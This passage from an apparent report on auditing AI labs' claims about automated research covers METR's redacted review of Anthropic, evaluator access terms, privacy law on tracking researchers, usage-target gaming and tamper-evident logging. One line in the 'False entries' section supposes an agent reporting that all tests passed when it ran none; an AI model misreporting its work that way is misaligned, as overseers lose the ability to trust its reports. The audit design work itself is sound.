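METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version contains METR's main conclusions but omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

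In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence for it. He also compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. Protecting a trade secret does not obviously require leaving out that doubt. METR had access to the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which is a good argument for letting auditors read the internal drafts of any document they check.

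Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He suggests that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. This partly answers McCandlish, since a second reader with the full report could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity several weeks before the report appeared, made the more general case for publishing evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should have to trust only that an evaluator isn't lying, not its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, readers can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. Companies can also learn from one another's safety work, and outsiders who would gain less from faster AI can help set standards. METR concedes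 that its autumn report falls short of this standard and leaves the public relying on its judgement more than is ideal.

McCandlish's argument is strongest for the details of how Anthropic improves its models, and would be much weaker for an audit of the 26%. There the auditor could publish the number of tasks tested, the number they would have placed at a different level, and the corrected percentage, without naming any training methods. The company might reasonably ask them to remove the titles of sensitive tasks, but rivals could learn very little from an error rate. The agreement can therefore list in advance the results the company may not redact, and let it remove other details only within named categories. If an exact number would reveal something valuable, such as the size of a computing cluster, the auditor can publish a range instead.

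### When the company refuses a request

Even when it gave METR wide access in the autumn, Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company that can cancel a test partway through could also cancel one that is going badly. The agreement should therefore require the auditor to publish a list of the tests the company refused or stopped.

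The auditor can also show how much refusals could change the reported figure. Suppose a company reports 26% at AL4 and the auditor asks for the records behind 200 of those tasks. The company refuses access to 20, and the records for the other 180 support the AL4 rating in 171 cases. If all the refused tasks were rated correctly, 191 of the 200 ratings would be correct, and the 26% would fall to about 24.8%. If all of them were rated wrongly, only 171 would be correct, and it would fall to about 22.2%. Publishing both results gives the company a reason to cooperate, because each refusal widens the range at the lower end. This calculation leaves out any AI-led work that the company missed.

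Some refusals are too serious to handle by reporting a range. If the company will not let the auditor search any records beyond the company's own task list, the auditor cannot test whether the list is complete. The auditor then has to limit the conclusion to the listed tasks or decline to give one. The agreement should protect the auditor's right to resign and to say so publicly. Otherwise, a company could stop cooperating and still tell investors that an audit was under way.

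### AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) give readers a short way to tell a brief review from a deep one. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

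These levels are separate from the AL0 to AL5 scale, so an audit at AAL-1 could check the reported share of work at AL4.

METR's autumn assessment had unusually wide access, but it ran for a fixed period, and Anthropic's staff gathered much of the data. Those terms would not have protected METR against a company determined to mislead it. Most audits of an AI-use figure would have the same weakness. The auditor might show that the records support the 26%, but would still be trusting the company not to have created a second set of records to show the auditor.

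### Embedded evaluators

A team that works inside the company all year is harder to mislead than one that only visits. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

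METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR can also publish without approval, though Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material it had to remove and say whether it agrees with the removal.

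These terms are much better for readers than those of the autumn assessment, which McCandlish described as a separate project that began well before the embedding. Under the autumn terms, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed some evidence on the grounds that other developers might benefit from it. The newer categories, as CNA and UA.News report them, do not obviously let Anthropic withhold a fact just because a competitor could use it. How narrowly Anthropic interprets them will become clear when an embedded report first contains numbers that embarrass the company.

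Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. But large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people cannot read everything that Anthropic's agents produce, but they could check one figure using a well-drawn sample if their agreement makes that part of the job. Their main task in Amodei's essay, however, is to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether the models behave as intended.

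Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has, a problem that extra staff would not solve. METR is relying on a pledge, without the legal right of access that bank examiners have.

### Official requirements for auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does little to change that. Anthropic describes it as a pledge by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary, so an auditor whom a company turns away cannot use it to demand the records.

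Two California bills introduced in 2025 address who may do the checking. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Enrolment would help readers identify the auditor, but the auditor would still need an agreement with the company to search its task list and agent logs.

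## Protecting the researchers whose work is recorded

The audit depends on records of what an AI company's researchers do all day, but the researchers do not sign the company's access agreement with the auditor. To check one task that Anthropic placed at AL4, an auditor may need to read a researcher's Slack messages and instructions to an agent, and see how long the researcher took to approve the agent's work. After a few hundred tasks, the audit files could describe how particular people work in more detail than most managers see.

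### Time tracking under Metric 8

Metric 8 on the list by Chan and colleagues, which they nickname "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time tracker, would require collecting even more data. Software would monitor each researcher's screen, and an AI system would sort the activity into categories. Some cover ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments and attending meetings, and others cover work with AI, such as instructing a coding assistant or reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time its researchers spend on each category.

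An auditor could use these shares to check a company's claims. If a company says that AI leads a quarter of its research, but its researchers still spend most of the day writing code themselves, the company should explain the discrepancy. The shares would show how much time people spend overseeing AI, but not how hard they are concentrating. They could also change simply because the company had changed its priorities.

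Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the software could worry employees. The published averages would reveal little about any individual, but the software has to monitor every screen to produce them. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe continuous monitoring as "not practical or socially acceptable for humans".

### The case against recording researchers

Meta tried something similar in 2026, though to train AI agents rather than to measure automation. Its software logged employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks. Within weeks more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against it, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. They objected to the loss of privacy and to having no control over when the software recorded them. Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask to leave the programme. In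 June it paused the whole programme after exposing sensitive data to the entire company, as Washenko (2026) reports in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*.

Constant observation does harm even if nobody misuses the data. Good researchers spend hours staring at a chart or following an idea that fails, and they may stop working this way if software is classifying every minute. Few researchers can freely refuse monitoring, because the company asking for their consent also pays their salary.

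The company would also have the data when it next chose whom to promote or dismiss. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta said it would not use its tracking data in performance reviews. But Fortune (2026) notes that Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) reports that 26 employees sued Meta over its May layoffs. They allege that the company considered their token use and kept counting it while people were on sick or parental leave. Those claims are unproven, but any measure of activity will make someone on leave look unproductive unless the company corrects for the absence.

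Recording one person's work also exposes other people. Meta's software ran on hundreds of websites, including LinkedIn and Slack, according to an analysis by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A screenshot of Slack might contain a colleague's message about an illness or a dispute with a manager. Removing names from the results may not protect people much. In a team of four, a manager who knows how three people work can often deduce the fourth person's numbers from the average.

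For the public, the most serious effect of recording researchers' work is probably on safety. A researcher who doubts that a new model is safe may first say so in a tentative message to a friend at work, and may not write that message if they expect a manager, an AI rater and an outside auditor to read it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires the largest developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report safety concerns, but a screen recorder could reveal who had used it. An audit that made researchers less willing to warn one another would do more harm than good, even if it produced a precise percentage.

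Researchers' screens show unreleased models and training methods. A tracker that copies those screens would gather these secrets in one place, where a thief could take them all at once. The researcher whose screen was copied might then get the blame.

These objections apply much more strongly to Metric 8 than to an audit that samples existing records. Code repositories and agent traces exist with or without an audit, and a sample of 300 tasks covers only a small part of them. To learn how researchers spend their time, the auditor could ask volunteers to keep a diary on a few randomly chosen days. Diaries are less accurate than tracking software, but they let people leave out private conversations.

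### European privacy law

In Europe, whether a less intrusive method is available also matters legally. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which includes most records of what an identifiable employee does. A company needs a lawful basis for using such data. Consent is usually a poor basis at work, so the company would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". It would have to show that it needs the data for the audit and that employees' interests do not outweigh its own. The GDPR also requires the company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose, keep it no longer than necessary, and tell people what it is doing.

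Systematic monitoring of staff will usually require a data protection impact assessment. Before collection starts, the company describes what it will record, why this is necessary and proportionate, what the risks to employees are, and how it will reduce them. EU countries can add their own rules on employment data, so a company with researchers in Paris and Munich may have to follow both countries' rules.

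Amazon's French warehouses show how regulators and courts apply these principles. Workers there carried scanners that recorded each task, and Amazon kept all the data and resulting performance statistics for 31 days. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the company €32 million. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator objected to indicators such as one that flagged a scanner left idle for ten minutes or more, and found that weekly statistics for each worker would have been enough for appraisal and training.

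Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The court accepted three indicators that CNIL had ruled unlawful, including the one for idle scanners, partly because each had a narrow purpose. But it upheld CNIL's finding on storage because Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days.

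The ruling suggests that a company should be able to justify keeping each kind of record for as long as it does, though it does not create a 31-day limit for audits, which serve a different purpose. Metric 8 needs only average shares of time, so the company would struggle to justify keeping the screen images once the software had classified them.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer, a Romanian company, had asked him to open a messenger account for customers. The company read his messages, found some to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use. The Court held that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company warned him in advance that it might read the content. It told national courts to consider how far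 the monitoring went, the reasons for it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and the consequences for the employee. For an audit, a count of Slack messages is therefore easier to justify than their text. A company that plans to show an auditor the text should tell staff beforehand.

In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court found that a works council had no such right over employees' use of ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see the usage data. Company-wide telemetry does let the employer see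 such data, so an auditor who wants it from a German office should allow time for negotiation.

### British and American rules

The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU and remains bound by judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In guidance published in October 2023, its Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to define the purpose of monitoring, choose the least intrusive method and inform workers. The guidance also applies these principles to people working from home, where a screen recorder is more likely to capture family life.

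American law protects staff much less. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages, but has broad exceptions for consent and ordinary business activity. An employer can often rely on a policy that staff accepted when they joined as consent. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules. None of the three states requires the employer to prove that the monitoring is necessary.

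The law is different in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Since 2023, the state's main privacy law has given employees of larger companies the right to know what data their employer collects and, with exceptions, to correct or delete it. The law also limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. State regulations that took effect in January 2026 require a company to do a risk assessment before it uses automated processing to infer someone's performance at work from systematic observation. Metric 8 could easily fall under that rule if its results revealed how individuals perform. California also generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording, so a tracker could not simply record meeting audio.

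A company with offices in several countries could apply the strictest rules to everyone. If it instead records only its American staff, its published figure will cover only them, and the auditor should make sure that the company says so.

### How tracking distorts the figure

People change how they work when they know their employer counts their AI use. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by the tokens they consumed, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees automated pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several believed managers were tracking it anyway, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon later took the rankings offline, and a senior executive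 asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026).

At Meta, an employee built a similar ranking of about 85,000 colleagues, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user's total was about 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. The Decoder reports that some people left agents running for hours to raise their totals. A measure of AI's share of the work based on Meta's token count would have included that waste.

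*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a field study of a medical-device company, gives a better idea of how large the distortion can be. The company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. More people tried the assistant, but monthly counts clustered at the target, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company later cut the target to 100, at different times in different branches. Total queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall.

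Together, those estimates imply that 69 of every 100 queries before the change were useful work. Afterwards there were about 70 queries, of which 66 were useful. Measured use fell by almost a third, but useful work barely changed. AI researchers have more reason to use these tools than most staff at a device maker, so the 31% may not carry over to them. Still, the study shows that a target can produce a large false signal even when every log entry is genuine.

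An auditor's ordinary checks for false records would not catch this, because the agents really ran and the tokens appear on the bill. If AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 tasks and staff invent ten more for it to lead, its share rises from 26% to about 33% (36 of 110) with no increase in useful work.

Tracking can also lower the figure. Gong and colleagues note that workers may fear for their jobs if they show what AI can do. A researcher with that fear might use a personal account or describe an agent's work as their own.

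At the start of the audit, the company should disclose any AI-use targets, rankings and bonuses that applied during the period. The auditor can look for usage counts that cluster just above a target, and compare use before and after the company introduced the target. For a sample of agent runs, the auditor can check whether anyone used the output. A jump in use after a new target does not prove that researchers padded their use, since some will have found the tool useful once they tried it.

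### Safeguards and their cost to the auditor

A ban on using audit data in appraisals or dismissals takes almost no evidence away from the auditor, and it should improve the data by removing a reason to pad it. Convincing staff that the ban will be honored is difficult, as Amazon found. The company can keep the data in a system that managers cannot open and let the auditor check who has opened it. The ban will achieve little if managers can get the same numbers from another dashboard.

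If the company replaces names with codes (pseudonyms), the auditor can still follow one person's work across several tasks. A researcher may have different usernames in Slack, the code repository and the agent platform, so the company has to give all three the same code. A mistake could credit one researcher with another's work. The auditor can test the matching with volunteers who agree to reveal their names. Colleagues may still recognise a person from their projects or writing style. For the company, the records also remain personal data under the GDPR as long as it can link the codes to names.

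Researchers who fear their employer more than the auditor gain little protection from keeping the analysis on the company's own systems, where the company can watch what the auditor opens.

An AI model can also read the private records and pass on only its classifications. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used this approach on about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, from about 235,000 people. A model sorted each session by type of work and estimated who had made the decisions. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic compared the classifications with telemetry and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

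That comparison supports the labels for type of work much more than the estimates of who decided what, because a code change doesn't show whose idea it was. The study also left out agents that run without a person in the session, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. An auditor who sees only the model's summaries cannot tell when the model has misread a session, so auditors need to read at least a small random sample of the original sessions, perhaps after the people recorded in them have removed private passages.

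Deleting records quickly protects staff but prevents the auditor from rechecking them. As a compromise, the auditor could draw a random sample each week, have the company preserve those records and let the remaining personal data expire. The auditor could not enlarge the sample later if the first results looked suspicious. The company would also learn early which tasks the auditor had chosen, so someone outside the company should hold a sealed copy of the sampled records.

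Opt-outs like Meta's reduce the evidence less predictably. If the people who opt out use AI less than their colleagues, the measured share will be too high. The auditor should report how many people opted out and from which teams.

### A minimum group of 10 and a team of 6

Many organisations that publish statistics about people withhold results for very small groups. For example, a laboratory of 60 researchers might set a minimum group size of 10 when it reports the share of tasks that AI leads.

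| Team | People | Tasks | Tasks that AI leads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 24 | 240 | 84 | 35% |
| Data | 18 | 180 | 45 | 25% |
| Testing | 12 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Research planning | 6 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| All | 60 | 600 | 156 | 26% |

The rule hides the research planning team. If the laboratory also leaves that team out of its total, it will report that AI led 153 of 540 tasks, or about 28%, instead of 26%. This figure is too high because the hidden team uses AI less than the others. If those six people were instead building automated research tools, and AI led 54 of their 60 tasks, the true total would be 34.5%, about 6 points above the published 28%.

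A reader of the three published rows would see that AI leads 20% to 35% of each listed team's tasks, but would miss the team where it leads almost none. Small teams may well differ from large ones in this way, since few people set a laboratory's research direction.

The threshold can also create a false trend. Suppose the planning team grows to 10 people and 100 tasks, and AI still leads 5% of those tasks. The team now enters the published total, which falls from 28.3% to 24.7%, while the true figure falls only from 26% to 24.7%.

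Including the hidden team in the total would correct it, but anyone could then subtract the three visible teams' figures from the overall 156 AI-led tasks out of 600 and find that AI led 3 of the hidden team's 60 tasks. The laboratory could instead combine testing and research planning into one group of 18 people, with AI leading 27 of 180 tasks, or 15%. The total would stay at 26%, and nobody could work out the planning team's share from the published numbers. But readers would no longer see that AI led 20% of tasks in testing and 5% in planning.

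The auditor can recover part of that information by examining the small team's records inside the company. They could then publish figures for the total and the combined group, and state that AI's share varies widely within the group. Colleagues would still learn something about the six planners from that statement, so the auditor should ask the planners about it before publication.

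## Making sure the logs are unaltered and complete

An AI company controls the machines that store the records an auditor reads. If an administrator deletes some agent traces or edits a few lines in others, the remaining files may look normal. The auditor therefore needs evidence of the logs' integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed or removed entries since the software wrote them, and completeness means that the software recorded everything it should have. Cryptography provides strong evidence of integrity with little computation but helps much less with completeness, which the auditor has to test in other ways.

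### Hash chains

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

A hash chain links log entries in order. The software hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry, hashes the two together, and continues in this way:

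*Yⱼ* = H(*Yⱼ₋₁*, entry *j*)

Suppose the fourth entry in an agent trace shows that an engineer stopped the agent and chose a different method. If someone deletes that entry to make the task look like AL4, every hash from the fourth onwards changes. An auditor who already holds the original final hash can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches. Git, the version-control system that most developers use, links saved changes similarly, although developers can squash or rewrite that history.

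If nobody outside holds the final hash, an insider can delete an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme that makes this harder by adding a secret key. The software uses the key to compute a code for each entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001, but can't run the hash function backwards to recover earlier keys and forge earlier entries. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the starting key, so it can recalculate all the others and check the log. The log also begins with an opening record, which the trusted machine acknowledges, and ends with a closing record. Without these records, an attacker could cut off the end of the log, or delete it all, and claim that the missing entries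 never existed.

This scheme works against an intruder who breaks in after logging has begun, but less well against the company itself, which could keep copies of the old keys instead of erasing them. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log's operator is untrustworthy from the start, which is safer for an audit. In its design, outsiders keep hashes of the log from earlier dates and demand proof that the current log is consistent with them.

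### Merkle trees and two kinds of proof

A hash chain is slow to check because the auditor needs every link between the entry being checked and the final hash. Crosby and Wallach calculate that proving one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data this way. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it.

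Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify a tree of this kind for public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers. A log of eight entries would have this structure:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | R = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) |
| Groups of four | h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄); h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈) |
| Pairs | h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂); h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄); h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆); h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈) |
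| Single entries | h₁ to h₈ |

The software adds one prefix to a log entry before hashing it and a different prefix to a pair of hashes before hashing them together, so nobody can pass off such a pair as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose the auditor has the root R and a copy of entry 3. The company supplies three hashes, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, and the auditor does the rest:

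1. Hash entry 3 to get h₃.
2. Combine h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Combine h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄.
4. Combine h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compare the result with R.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the company calculated R, and nobody has altered it since. The proof needs one hash for each level below the root, or about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. (Crosby and Wallach's proofs were larger partly because they also included labels for searching the log.) An auditor who samples 300 of those entries would need less than 300 kilobytes of proofs.

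A consistency proof shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday, with root M = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆), and eight on Tuesday, with root R. The company supplies h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The auditor combines the first two and checks that the result is M. They then combine h₅₆ with h₇₈, combine h₁₂₃₄ with that result, and check that they get R. Since h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆ go into both roots, the first six entries must be the same in both logs. For a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes. An auditor with a root for each day of August could check the whole month with 30 proofs, totalling about 30 kilobytes.

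A billion entries is a realistic size for a log. If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform produced one entry every ten seconds, the log would grow by 3,000 entries a second and reach a billion in under four days. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, and would have handled 10,500 if the signatures had been calculated elsewhere. The computation required for the cryptography is therefore not a good reason for a company to do without it.

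### Lodging the root with an outsider

A root is useful to the auditor only if the company can't replace it. At fixed times, the company signs a short statement giving the root, the number of entries and the time, and sends it to someone outside the company. The signature stops the company from later denying that it made the statement. If someone then edits an old entry, the company can rebuild the tree and sign a new root, but it can't produce a consistency proof between the outsider's root and the new one.

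The outsider learns almost nothing about the company's work, because a root does not reveal the entries beneath it. The number of entries does show roughly how busy the agents are, so a company might give that number only to the auditor.

Anyone who wants to alter the records has to do so before the company sends out the next root, which gives them at most an hour if it sends one every hour. They also don't yet know which tasks the auditor will sample, so they would have to falsify a large share of the log as they went along. The schedule for sending roots should be fixed in advance, because a company that chose its own times could alter the records of a bad week before sending the root. The auditor should ask for an explanation of any root that arrives late.

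A dishonest company could still keep two logs, one genuine and one doctored, and give different roots to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show different users inconsistent versions of itself, but their specification doesn't include a remedy. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing the roots somewhere public, such as a newspaper. *Rekor v2 GA*, from Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a public log of software signatures, says the log will soon include witnessing, in which an independent party checks that each new root extends the previous one before adding its own signature. An AI company could get much of the same benefit by sending every root to both its auditor and a regulator, who would compare them.

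Several 2026 papers apply these methods to AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that signs the record of a complete agent session, adds a timestamp from a trusted service, and enters the record in a Merkle log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) is a proposed internet standard meant to let different services for logging signed statements work together. If AI companies adopted a common format like this, an auditor could check several companies with the same tools.

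### False entries and old entries

A lodged root shows that an entry has not changed, but the entry may have been false when the software wrote it. If an agent reports that all its tests passed when it ran none, the log will preserve the false report. An entry can also be true but misleading. For example, an engineer might work out a method on a whiteboard and then type it as a single request, and the trace would show only the request.

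The proofs cannot rule out changes made before a company lodged its first root. Suppose the company lodges its first root on 1 November and an auditor examines traces from August. The proofs can show that nobody has altered the traces since 1 November, but someone could have altered them in September or October. This would be a particular problem for a claim about growth, such as Anthropic's comparison of February with August, because the auditor would need roots from both periods. For records older than the first root, the auditor can look for copies that the company could not easily have changed, such as backups at an outside cloud provider.

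### Testing for missing entries

The best way to get a complete log is to make unlogged work impossible. Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually refuse certificates that do not appear in a log, which would give issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. Similarly, an AI company could make its agent platform refuse any run without a receipt from the log, which is a signed promise to add the entry. Anyone who holds a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the company can't supply one, the receipt is evidence against the company.

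The software must also save each entry before confirming that it is saved, or a crash could destroy an entry that has already been confirmed. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines this step for records of AI policy decisions, measuring the path from the system's confirmation of a record to the record's recovery. Even if the confirmations are reliable, the auditor has to check that agents can't run outside the logged system, such as on a researcher's own machine.

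A simple way to detect missing entries is to number every entry in sequence and look for gaps. If a trace jumps from entry 57 to entry 61, the auditor asks what happened to the three in between. The gap may be innocent, because some databases reserve a number and don't reuse it if the operation fails. No gap appears if a run was never logged or if entries are missing from the end of a trace. To detect missing final entries, the auditor can look for runs with an opening record but no closing one.

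To find missing runs, the auditor needs a second record of the same activity, made by a different system. Many agent runs pass through a network gateway, for example, and most use computing power that the company is billed for. Suppose the agent log lists 9,600 runs and the gateway lists 9,000, of which 8,730 also appear in the agent log. The agent log therefore captured 97% of the runs that the gateway recorded. If it captured the same share of all runs, the true total is about 9,897 (9,600 / 0.97). The agent log is missing 270 runs that the gateway recorded and an estimated 27 that neither system did. This estimate relies on the two systems missing runs independently. If one power cut stopped both, or if someone kept a secret project off both, the true number of missing runs would be higher.

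The auditor can also create test events and check whether they reach the log. If they start 300 agent runs, keep a private list of them, and later find all 300 in the log, they can say with 95% confidence that the log misses no more than about 1% of runs. This is because, if the log missed a share *p* of all runs, the chance of finding all 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. If one of the 300 were missing, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 test runs with none missing.

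The calculation assumes that the test runs are typical of all runs. If the auditor starts all 300 from one account on a quiet afternoon, the result may not hold for other accounts or busier times. The test runs should cover different teams, tools and times of day in roughly the proportions of real work, and the company should not be able to recognise them. The six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal tools would be well placed to do this. Afterwards the auditor has to remove the test runs from the data so that they don't inflate the AI-use figure.

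A gap of 1% would make little difference to a figure like Anthropic's. A list of 15,000 tasks that omitted 1% of the true total would be missing about 152. The 26% would become 26.7% if AI had led all of the missing tasks and 25.7% if it had led none. But test runs on an agent platform measure only how well the company records agents, so they provide no evidence about missing human work.

### Who holds the keys

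Who should hold the key depends on the type of key. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, anyone with the starting key can calculate every later key and forge any entry. The company should therefore not keep a copy, but if the auditor holds the only one, the company could accuse the auditor of forgery. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the company signs each root with a private key, and the auditor checks it with a public key that can't create signatures.

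The team that publishes the AI-use figure should not control the private key. A separate security team could keep it in a hardware device that signs roots but never releases the key. The company should also use a different key for each log, as Laurie and colleagues require, so that someone who steals one key can't sign roots for the other logs. The thief could still sign false roots from then on, but couldn't change the roots that outsiders already hold.

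Schneier and Kelsey point out that a single trusted machine is a huge target. They suggest dividing the starting key among several machines, so that a thief would have to break into, say, three out of five. They also suggest that machines regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. An AI company could do this with its agent platform, code repository and messaging system. Anyone who altered an old entry in one log would have to alter the others too to hide the change.

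### Retention and deletion

An AI company has to keep the full traces for as long as the access agreement requires, because an auditor who has only the hash of a deleted trace can't tell who directed the work. Sigstore similarly tells its users to keep the signed statements they make about their software, because its new log doesn't store them. The AI company can keep the roots indefinitely, since a year of daily roots takes up about 12 kilobytes.

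Privacy law may require the company to delete much of the rest sooner. Crosby and Wallach describe a method called safe deletion. Each entry has a label that shows whether the company must keep it, and the labels form part of the hashes in the tree. When the company deletes a group of entries, it keeps the group's hash and label, which prove that the group contained nothing marked for keeping. In a test on four million server events, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from one machine. They could delete 98% of the events and 95% of the tree and still prove that they had deleted nothing they should have kept.

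The method relies on correct labels. A company that marks an embarrassing trace as disposable could delete it and still produce a valid proof. The auditor should therefore agree on the labelling rule with the company beforehand and check a sample of entries before the company deletes them. Before then, they should also check that the roots are consistent, because some older proofs become impossible once the entries are gone.

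Deleting an entry may not hide its contents, because someone could guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether the result matches the entry's hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the entry.

### When the logging software changes

Companies often update their logging software, sometimes during the period a figure covers. Under Laurie and colleagues' specification, a log can't change its hash function, so the operator has to freeze the old log, publish its final root and start a new one. Sigstore is running the old and new versions of its log in parallel and promises a year's notice before it freezes the old one. An AI company could also make the old log's final root the first entry in the new log, so that nobody can later drop the old log's last few days.

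Even if the handover preserves every entry, the new software may count differently. Suppose the old version writes one record for an agent and all the sub-agents it starts, while the new version writes a record for each. If the average agent starts two sub-agents, the number of agent records triples. A company that counted each record as a task might go from 26 AI-led tasks out of 100 to 78 out of 152, so AI's share would appear to rise from 26% to 51%. To measure the effect, the company can run both versions for a week and compare their counts. If it has already switched off the old version, the auditor should ask for separate figures for the periods before and after the change.

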